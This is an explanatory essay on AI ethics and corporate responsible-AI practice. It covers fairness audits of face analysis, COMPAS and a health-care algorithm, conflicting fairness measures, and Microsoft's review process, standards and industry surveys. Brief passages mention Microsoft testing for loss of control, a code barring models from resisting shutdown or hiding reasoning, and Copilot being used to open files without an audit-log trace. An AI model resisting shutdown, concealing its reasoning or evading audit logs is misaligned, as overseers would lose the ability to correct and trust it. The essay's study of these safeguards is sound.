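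## How AI ethics turns documented harm into audits and fairness measures

Research in AI ethics usually starts with someone a system has already harmed. When Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at MIT, face-detection software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. She is Black, and she suspected that the software also failed to detect other people with dark skin. Her own experience couldn't prove this, since software makes mistakes with everybody. To find out, a researcher has to compare error rates across groups. If the rate is much higher for one group, she can look for the cause and demand that somebody fix the system or stop using it. This comparison is a kind of audit, a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ideally by someone independent of it.

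AI ethics researchers can usually identify people who have been harmed, so they can show that their subject is real more easily than AI safety researchers can. They have more difficulty establishing what counts as unfair, who caused it and what would put it right.

### The founding cases

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Two existing collections of test photographs were a poor basis for the comparison, because about 80 per cent of the people in one and 86 per cent in the other had lighter skin. The researchers made their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type. The products made these errors:

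| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall, the products were right about 88 to 94 per cent of the time, a figure a company could have truthfully advertised without revealing the gaps. To check whether poorer photographs from some African parliaments explained those gaps, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses. All of Microsoft's errors on those portraits were on darker-skinned women. They left open whether the cause was skin tone itself or something associated with it, such as face shapes that were rare in the training data.

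The researchers sent their results to Microsoft, Face++ and IBM before publication, and all three released new versions within about seven months of the audit's public launch. A second audit in August 2018 found that the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon's product, which the first audit hadn't covered, misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Public embarrassment probably helped bring about the improvements at the other three companies, though nobody knows how well Amazon's product would have done a year earlier. In June 2020, during protests over racism in American policing, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would not sell the technology to police for the time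 being.

The best-known example from the courts also began with individuals. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, compared two people arrested in Florida for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, and a friend had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had already been to prison for armed robbery, had shoplifted tools. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, rated Borden high-risk and Prater low-risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics from a warehouse.

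Two cases are weak evidence, so the reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they matched the scores to criminal records and checked who had reoffended within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. It made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, rating 48 per cent of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28 per cent of Black reoffenders.

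Courts went on using COMPAS. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could consider the score at sentencing, but it required written warnings, including one that studies had raised questions about how such scores classify minority offenders. The investigation had a larger effect on research, because ProPublica published its data, which hundreds of researchers used to test ideas about fairness.

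Some victims never learn that a system has harmed them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's costs for the following year, on the assumption that patients with high costs would be the sick ones.

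In the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, the researchers found that costs were predicted about equally well for both groups. But among patients whose scores were just high enough to qualify automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, so the cost predictions underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including discrimination, lower trust in doctors, and obstacles such as transport.

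The researchers simulated a fairer programme by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. In the real programme, doctors also helped decide who joined, but they corrected only a small part of the disparity. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, confirmed the bias and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost. By their measure, the new version cut the bias by 84 per cent.

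Researchers now run similar comparisons on language models. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases, half real and half invented. They presented each case 32 times, changing only details about the patient such as race, income, housing or sexuality. The models recommended mental-health assessments for some patients labelled LGBTQIA+ six to seven times as often as was clinically appropriate. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. No patient received this advice, so in one respect the study resembles a safety test, which is meant to find bad behaviour before anybody relies on the system. The design also isolates a cause better than the older ones, because only the label differed.

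### Fairness measures that conflict

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that its score was fair to both races. It had a good argument, because among defendants COMPAS rated higher risk, similar proportions of Black and white people later reoffended. ProPublica and Northpointe were using different definitions of fairness, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows how they are related. The table applies these definitions to ProPublica's counts, treating medium and high scores as "higher risk".

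| Measure | What has to be equal across groups | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all defendants rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Equal error rates | Share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Equal error rates | Share of reoffenders rated low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive parity | Share of those rated higher risk who reoffend | 63% | 59% |

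Demographic parity, which Chouldechova calls statistical parity, does not depend on what people go on to do. It can make sense for hiring or university admissions, but she thinks it is hard to justify for predicting crime. Equal error rates, also called "equalised odds", require each group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. A weaker version, "equal opportunity", looks only at people who do have the predicted outcome. COMPAS came close enough to predictive parity for Chouldechova to count it as satisfied, but its error rates differed widely between groups.

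One might hope to build a better score that satisfies both. Chouldechova shows that in general nobody can, using an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. Predictive parity means PPV is the same in every group. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who are not rated high-risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but are rated high-risk.

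Suppose that PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffend and only 30 per cent of group B do. In group A, the score flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders. Since 70 per cent of the people it flags must be reoffenders, it flags 500 people altogether, including 150 of the 500 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 30 per cent. In group B, the score flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 300 people altogether, including 90 of the 700 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is about 13 per cent.

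So a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label, although the label is equally reliable in both groups. A designer could raise group B's false positive rate to 30 per cent by flagging another 120 harmless people, but that would be absurd, and only half of the group's high-risk labels would then be correct. She could instead flag fewer people in group A, but she would miss more of its reoffenders. If the base rates differ, only perfect prediction removes the conflict. In the Broward County data they were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

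The equation doesn't show which measure to use, because each one protects people from a different wrong. A judge has reason to want predictive parity, since otherwise the same score would mean different things for different defendants. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, because it is his chance of being locked up for nothing. Future victims have reason to care about the false negative rate. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is 2.6 to more than 15 times as serious as a false alarm, but anyone who uses such a figure is making a judgment about how much a harmless person's liberty is worth.

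The harm from an error also depends on how the score is used. If a high score means a longer sentence, false positives do most of the harm to the people scored. If it means extra help, as in the health-care programme, the people whom the score misses lose out. This is why Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. It also seems a good reason to distrust any company that calls its system "fair" without saying which measure it used.

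The recorded outcomes may also be distorted. ProPublica counted people as reoffenders if they faced new charges that led to a jail booking, but police don't catch everyone who commits a crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rate for Black defendants will be too high, and a score could satisfy predictive parity by accurately predicting unfair arrests. The health-care software had the same fault because it used spending to measure medical need. A fairness measure that relies on a distorted outcome can't correct the distortion.

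Later researchers also found faults in ProPublica's work. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the newsroom kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data. This inflated the base rates and predictive values but left the false positive and false negative rates intact, so the main finding still held. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* disputes ProPublica's further claim that race affected scores even after adjusting for age and criminal history. ProPublica's model assumed a simple relationship between age and the score, an assumption that now looks wrong. The article also argues that COMPAS scores may often be miscalculated, and that outsiders can't easily detect the errors because the formula is secret.

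### Causes outside the model

Roytburg and Miller contrast the sociotechnical diagnosis usual in AI ethics, which looks beyond the system itself, with AI safety's tendency to blame a badly specified objective. Both diagnoses apply to the health-care software. Its designers wanted to find sick people but had the software predict costs, and changing that objective helped a great deal. The wrong objective doesn't explain why sick Black patients cost less than equally sick white ones, though, and a hospital that only changed the software would leave those Black patients with the same obstacles to seeing a doctor.

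The diagnosis also changes what counts as a remedy. A more accurate face-recognition system can prevent mistaken arrests, but it also makes it easier to track people who have done nothing wrong. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation that found police were more likely to run face-recognition searches on African Americans than on other people. IBM caused a new harm when it tried to improve accuracy by building a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs without their subjects' consent. Many campaigners concluded that police shouldn't use the technology at all, and in 2019 San Francisco banned its city departments from using it.

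If harm depends on people's circumstances, it makes sense to consult them. Participatory methods range from interviews and workshops to letting those affected help design a system. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they thought the charity should choose recipients, and an algorithm combined the models by a vote. Participants thought the process was fairer, and it exposed inconsistencies in the staff's earlier decisions.

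This kind of work is rarer than the field's reputation suggests. Participatory or community-centred design was the main subject of only 94 of the 4,226 AI ethics papers from leading conferences that Silva and Oduro classified. About 69 per cent of the papers relied on automated metrics, around 10 per cent on data from participants and 5 per cent on audits. In *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), researchers in several fields said they lacked the time, money and access to participants that research with people requires. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", or involving people only for show.

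Documentation is cheaper, and engineers have adopted it more readily. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that describe how electronic components perform. A datasheet explains why the data were collected, whom they describe, whether those people consented and which uses are unsuitable. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed the model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses and reports its performance for different groups. Had Microsoft, IBM and Face++ published such figures, researchers would not have had to test photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians to find the gaps. But a company fills in its own model card, so a reader still has to trust the company or repeat the tests.

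The field has also produced many sets of principles. In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 of them from companies, governments and other bodies. The five most common principles were transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, but no principle appeared in all 84. Definitions of the shared terms varied, as did proposals for putting them into practice. Most of the documents came from rich countries, and no African or South American country had produced one of its own.

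### Stochastic parrots

In 2020 Gebru, who by then led Google's Ethical AI team with Mitchell, wrote a paper about large language models with the linguist Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argues that training ever larger models uses a lot of energy, and that the people most exposed to climate change are among the least likely to benefit from them. It also argues that text scraped from the internet over-represents people who are already powerful, and that developers were collecting more of it than anyone could document. The title refers to the claim that a language model strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Readers may therefore trust fluent text that has no understanding behind it. The paper recommends that developers weigh these harms first and put more effort into choosing and documenting their data.

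"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that language models string words together without reference to meaning. Of the paper's claims, this one has held up least well, because models now complete long software projects, which is hard to explain if they only parrot text. The paper's arguments about energy, data and misplaced trust don't depend on this claim. For example, a model that understood language could still learn prejudice from its training data.

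Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said that she had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline, although the company required two weeks, and that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. He said that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and that Google had accepted her decision to resign. Gebru said that she had not resigned. She said that she had offered to discuss a leaving date after her holiday if Google refused her conditions, and that the company fired her while she was away. Google ended her employment immediately, citing an email to colleagues in which she had criticised its record on diversity.

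In both accounts, Gebru issued an ultimatum and Google chose the date. The accounts differ on whether an ultimatum amounts to a resignation, and on whether the review was an ordinary quality check. Colleagues disputed that it was, saying that Google often approved papers at short notice. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is independent of the technology companies, and later co-wrote a critique of the ideologies behind AI safety with Émile Torres.

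Whoever was right about the resignation, many people in the field learned from the dispute that a company can stop its own researchers from publishing criticism of its products. This strengthened the case for auditors the company doesn't employ.

### Who acts on the findings

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, describes third-party audits as those done by journalists, independent researchers or others who have no contract with the company they examine. Their independence makes their findings more credible, but the company does not have to give them access. The founding studies worked around this in different ways. Buolamwini and Gebru tested products that anyone could use, ProPublica relied on open records, and Obermeyer and colleagues had a hospital's data. Most people who suspect that a system has wronged them have none of these. The Algorithmic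 Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, says that algorithmic audits have become popular but "remain poorly defined", so calling something an audit does little to show how thorough it was.

Courts and regulators can force a response to findings that journalists can publicise. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he hadn't committed, after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to an image from a shop's camera. He sued, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company's system had falsely flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The Algorithmic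 Justice League has also published a proposal for a federal office to oversee face recognition roughly as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines.

The academic audience meets mainly at FAccT and AIES. *Gender Shades*, the model-card proposal and *Stochastic Parrots* all appeared at FAccT, some under its earlier name. These conferences bring computer scientists together with lawyers, social scientists and philosophers, which helps when a study needs both to measure an outcome and to argue that it is wrong. Affected communities are supposed to be the most important audience, but they are the least able to attend. They judge the research by whether anything changes afterwards, and Borden got no remedy from the research that began with her case.

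### Weak principles, abstract measures and vague demands

Luke Munn, in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), argues that ethical principles for AI are meaningless because words such as "fairness" are vague enough for everyone to endorse, isolated because engineers' workplaces and courses mostly ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them carries no penalty. A firm may also publish principles to avoid regulation, which critics call ethics washing. Jobin and colleagues' findings support the charge of vagueness, and Google's principles did little to help Gebru.

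Principles can still be useful. The European Union's expert group included transparency and human oversight in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and the AI Act later made versions of both compulsory for some systems. A public promise also gives employees and journalists something to hold a company to. Munn's objection is strongest against principles with no other measures behind them, and it barely applies to the founding cases. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ changed their products because outsiders published error rates, and no principle had made them do it before.

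Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues (2019) offer a different criticism from within the field. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, they argue that fairness research often leaves out the setting that determines whether an outcome is fair. They call one version of this mistake the framing trap. A researcher may equalise a risk score's error rates and declare it fair, but judges decide who goes to jail. If they follow high scores for Black defendants and overlook them for white ones, the sentences will be unfair even though the score passed its test. The paper also describes a portability trap, in which designers move a tool to a new setting without checking that it still fits. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* makes a similar point about medicine, where patients and the consequences of mistakes vary by context.

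Selbst and colleagues are right, but measures can still find harm that nobody would otherwise see. Obermeyer and colleagues' measure worked because they knew enough about American health care to compare the software's scores with illness as well as spending. A researcher who had compared them only with spending would have called the software unbiased. The same people need to understand both the measure and the setting, which is harder to arrange than a new metric.

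Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint from engineers that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be morally important, but a programmer can't tell from them what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument, and it is partly true. The word "justice" doesn't help someone choose between equal error rates and predictive parity until somebody says what justice requires in that case.

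Many demands in AI ethics are specific. A company can report error rates for each group or train a health care model to predict illness instead of cost, and these are ordinary engineering tasks. Other demands are hard to build into a model because they are addressed to people who don't build it, such as a city council that can ban police face recognition. Engineers also accept vague goals elsewhere. "Alignment" was no more precise than "justice" when people began working on it, and they still disagree about whose values a system should follow.

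## How responsible AI turns principles into company reviews and compliance

Companies' own principles can be just as vague. Microsoft adopted six principles in 2018, and a year later it wrote an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, on whom engineers should ask, what they should test and when they should stop.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (September 2026) describes a rewritten Standard. Core requirements now apply to every model, platform and application. Extra requirements apply in some situations, such as when the product is an agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) or when users may become emotionally attached to it. A new chapter covers AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies. Because this is the company's own account, it is better evidence of what the procedure is than of how well it works.

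### One product's route to release

Copilot Health is a part of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, where people can ask about their health and add medical records and data from wearable devices. Some American adults have been able to use it since May 2026. The table shows the main steps for a product of this kind. It also draws on Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which predates the new Standard.

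| Step | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The team answers a few factual questions, and software assigns a risk level and a list of requirements | Product team |
| Impact assessment | The team writes down how the product could do harm and which uses it does not support | Product team, with advice from specialists in its division |
| Sensitive-use review | Specialists study the risks and set extra requirements | Office of Responsible AI |
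| Measurement and mitigation | Testers try to make the product misbehave, and engineers add safeguards and test again | Product team; a separate AI Red Team probes the riskiest products |
| Release decision | Reviewers check the evidence that the team has dealt with the risks | Product and assessment teams |
| User documentation | Microsoft publishes the product's abilities, limits and intended uses | Product team, sometimes with help from the Office of Responsible AI |
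| Monitoring | Staff collect complaints, study logs and investigate incidents | Product team and the Microsoft Security Response Center |

A product needs a sensitive-use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or chances in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Health products often meet the first two criteria.

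Copilot Health's reviewers worried that it would rely on poor sources, such as an unknown person's blog, and that it would answer without knowing enough. Microsoft gives the example of a user who mentions a sore calf but not a recent long-haul flight, a combination that can point to a blood clot. The team therefore designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions, used published criteria to identify credible sources, and added answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, tried the product and judged its safety and helpfulness.

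This looks like sensible work, but Microsoft's case study gives the number of clinicians and not the number of bad answers they found. Without that number, readers can't tell whether Copilot Health gave dangerous advice once in 50 answers or once in 50,000. Buolamwini and Gebru, by contrast, published error rates for face analysis that any reader could compare.

Microsoft does not allow deployments in restricted categories, which its Office of Responsible AI defines. For sensitive uses, the office can also impose requirements beyond those in the Standard. Some teams set their own limits. For example, the team behind a customer-service agent on Microsoft's website halts deployment if automated test results fall below a quality bar.

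It is harder to find out who makes the final decision. The Copilot Health case study names no official who approved the release. A Responsible AI Council, led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets every quarter to oversee the programme, and a board committee receives updates on its progress. The council's other members are corporate vice-presidents responsible for their own divisions' compliance. They come from across the business, including engineering and sales, so some probably also have products that a strict review would delay.

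Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features and more than 450 sensitive uses. In 2024, employees submitted 396 sensitive uses. These figures show that the programme is busy, but they don't measure how often a review changed or stopped anything. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that it did not consider a rising number of cases a success in itself.

Monitoring after release depends heavily on methods from computer security. The Security Response Center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Most of its case categories are old security ones, such as spoofing, tampering and denial of service, although 13 per cent of cases came under "AI-derived harm". Security researchers know how to report a bug, but patients passed over by a biased system, like the Black patients in Obermeyer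 and colleagues' study, have no reason to suspect a fault.

### Safety rules at the same company

Microsoft has separate rules for its most capable models, set out in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was updated in February 2026. Like other developers' frameworks, it ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Staff screen models with general tests of skills such as reasoning and software engineering, then examine the strongest ones more closely for five dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. If a model scores "high" or "critical" on any of these, the company must reduce the risk to "medium" or "low" before deployment. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't.

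Here the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive a written case that the team has reduced the risks enough and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Two of the five dangers, loss of control and manipulation, were new in 2026, and Microsoft is still working out how to test for them and how much risk to accept.

The framework leaves bias mostly to the general programme and to the customers who build products on a model. Microsoft's reason is that bias depends on how people use a system and on local laws and norms. This is partly right, but some bias, such as stereotypes from the training data, is in the model however people use it. Microsoft therefore reproduces the division between AI safety and AI ethics inside one company. Executive officers decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, while product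 teams and customers are largely responsible for dealing with discrimination.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) covers how a model should behave when its instructions conflict, on which the Standard and the framework give little guidance. The company issued it as a draft on 14 September. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that it runs to 37 pages and will guide model development from 2027. The code bars the company's own models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal, an education-technology magazine, reported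 that a model would have to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, and that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training.

The code follows promises Suleyman made in public. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), he said that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". A month later, in *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (Bloomberg, 2025), he promised not to continue developing a system that might "run away from us". Microsoft has not yet set a threshold for loss of control, so outsiders can't tell when that promise would apply.

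### Two standards for managing risk

Microsoft takes the names of its steps from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the American standards agency NIST published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and has four functions:

- Govern means deciding who is responsible for what, writing policies and training staff. It supports the other three functions.
- Map means finding out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could hurt. NIST expects an organisation to know enough after this to make a first decision about whether to go ahead at all.
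- Measure means testing for the risks on that map, with numbers where possible.
- Manage means deciding which risks to reduce first, reducing them, and settling whether development or deployment should proceed.

For Copilot Health, mapping included the user with the sore calf, measuring included the clinicians' judgements, and managing included the follow-up questions. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. Two hospitals could follow the framework, find the same error rate in the same diagnostic tool, and reach opposite decisions about using it. NIST had good reasons not to set a limit, since an error rate that is acceptable for film recommendations would be intolerable for cancer diagnoses. But a company can therefore follow the framework without meeting any particular standard of safety or fairness.

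Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It resembles NIST's framework, but organisations can be certified as meeting it. To qualify, an organisation sets up a management system for AI, with a policy, assigned roles, risk assessments, impact assessments, internal audits and a procedure for correcting mistakes. An outside auditor checks whether the system meets the standard and whether staff follow the system. Certificates normally last three years, with smaller audits in between.

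An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to a firm's process for managing AI. It does not show that a product is harmless, and an auditor can grant one without measuring a chatbot's error rates. The standard does require the firm to consider who might be harmed, but the firm decides how to respond, within the law.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office work, obtained its certificate in early 2025. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) reports that the certificates also cover GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers, and Foundry, a platform for building AI products. Yet outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log that Microsoft 365 customers rely on. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and fixed the flaw. A good management process should lead to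 this kind of response, but it can't guarantee that products will have no flaws.

### How companies grade themselves

Few firms have programmes as elaborate as Microsoft's. The best-known figures come from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and Stanford HAI's AI Index. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that about 500 organisations took part between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment, and none were from China.

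McKinsey scored the answers on four levels. At level 1 a firm has developed basic practices, at level 2 it is integrating them, at level 3 all the necessary practices are in place, and at level 4 the programme is comprehensive and proactive. The average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year. Only about 30 per cent of firms reached level 3 in strategy, governance or the control of AI agents. The share of firms with no responsible AI policy fell from 24 to 11 per cent.

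The survey relies on firms' reports about themselves, and many respondents were in effect assessing their own work. McKinsey devised the maturity scale and sells advice on the subject, so it benefits if clients conclude that they have improved but still have some way to go. The figures may still be accurate. A firm presumably knows whether it has a policy, so the fall from 24 to 11 per cent is more believable than a rise of 0.3 on the maturity scale.

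McKinsey also reports that firms spending at least $25 million on responsible AI are far more likely to get large financial benefits from AI, and concludes that such spending is "not a tax on innovation". But the biggest spenders are mostly very large companies, which may earn more from AI because they have more data, staff and customers. According to Stanford HAI, 41 per cent of firms with revenues of $30 billion or more expected to spend at least $25 million, while most firms with revenues under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. Firms where someone is clearly in charge of responsible AI have a higher average maturity score (2.6) than firms where nobody is (1.8), but that comparison has a similar weakness because appointing someone is part of what maturity means.

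Incident counts are less encouraging, though they are also hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Human editors check each submission, but the cases come largely from the English-language press, and the number can rise because people use AI more or because journalists write about it more. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, automatically collects news reports in many languages and counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

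In the survey, by contrast, the share of firms that reported any incident was 8 per cent in both years. Among those firms, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 per cent to half in the latest survey, but 8 per cent of 500 is only about 40 firms. The share of affected firms that called their response to incidents "excellent" fell from 28 to 18 per cent. This fall in confidence is probably more informative, since people rarely have a motive to criticise their own department.

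### Why companies do it, and which harms they notice

Companies pay for reviews and compliance work because they want to obey the law, keep customers, protect their reputation and avoid being sued. Employees may also care about the people their products affect, and some took responsible AI jobs for that reason. But the commercial motives are easier to defend in a budget meeting, and they affect which harms get attention.

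Law influences how companies practise responsible AI. In the survey, 60 per cent of firms said that the European Union's data-protection regulation had influenced their decisions about responsible AI, while 43 per cent named the EU's AI Act, 36 per cent ISO/IEC 42001 and 33 per cent NIST's framework. Only 12 per cent said that none of the listed rules had influenced them. Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting its Standard. It added loss of control and manipulation to its frontier framework after the EU finished a code of practice for general-purpose AI and California and New York passed laws on frontier models.

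Responsible AI work also addresses legal liability. Microsoft promises to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its AI produces, if they have used the built-in safeguards. In 2024 it also began measuring how readily its systems reproduced song lyrics, news articles and licensed code, which was prudent because musicians and newspapers can afford to sue.

Harms that cost the company little are more likely to be neglected. Stanford HAI's report of the survey gives these figures:

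| Risk | Firms that consider it relevant | Firms actively reducing it | Firms reducing it a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 53% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 29% |
| Job displacement | 16% | 11% | 12% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% | 4% |

Inaccurate answers and stolen data hurt the firm that uses the AI. Discrimination mainly hurts people the firm has turned away, who often aren't its customers and may never find out. Commercial incentives therefore explain this ranking fairly well, but not completely, because a firm that uses AI only to write software has less reason to worry about fairness than a bank does. Incentives also don't explain why work on fairness fell within a year. American politics may have contributed. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation,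 climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework. The survey didn't cover this, so the connection is a guess.

Microsoft's criteria for sensitive uses show that a programme can cover more than the firm's narrow interests. They include people's life chances and human rights, whether or not those people are customers. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for office workers, went through the same review as Copilot Health. Cowork refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or profile people by protected characteristics such as race, although some managers would presumably pay for both.

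### Is it ethics washing?

Critics make this charge against whole programmes as well as published principles. If they are right, staff should find that the company overrides the programme whenever it conflicts with a launch or a sale. Three studies interviewed staff about this.

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies for *Owning Ethics* (2019). They found that these "ethics owners" worked within three assumptions common in the industry: that its clever employees are the right people to solve ethical problems, that the solutions will be technical, and that the market limits what a company can do. An ethics owner can more easily win support for a bias-testing tool than for staying out of a market.

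Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many said their companies acted mainly under pressure from outsiders, such as journalists. Some did responsible AI work on top of their ordinary jobs, and it counted for little in their employers' measures of performance. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues describe companies whose practices did not match their policies. Product launches took priority, ethical improvements were hard to express in the metrics that determined success, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on. Workers who raised problems took a personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups.

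These studies rely on small samples of people who agreed to talk, and workers with a grievance may be more willing to do so. But the studies agree with one another, and they suggest that "washing" is an imperfect description. The practitioners were sincere and some of their work was useful, but they lacked the authority to make product managers listen. A company can get the reputational benefit of employing such people without planning to ignore them, because the pressure to launch will usually lead it to ignore them anyway.

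### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in its products. Two months later, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Twitter dismissed nearly all of its machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors.

Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in March 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. At the time of the reorganisation, a vice-president told the team that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Scott also co-leads Microsoft's Responsible AI Council. In November 2023,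 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI products.

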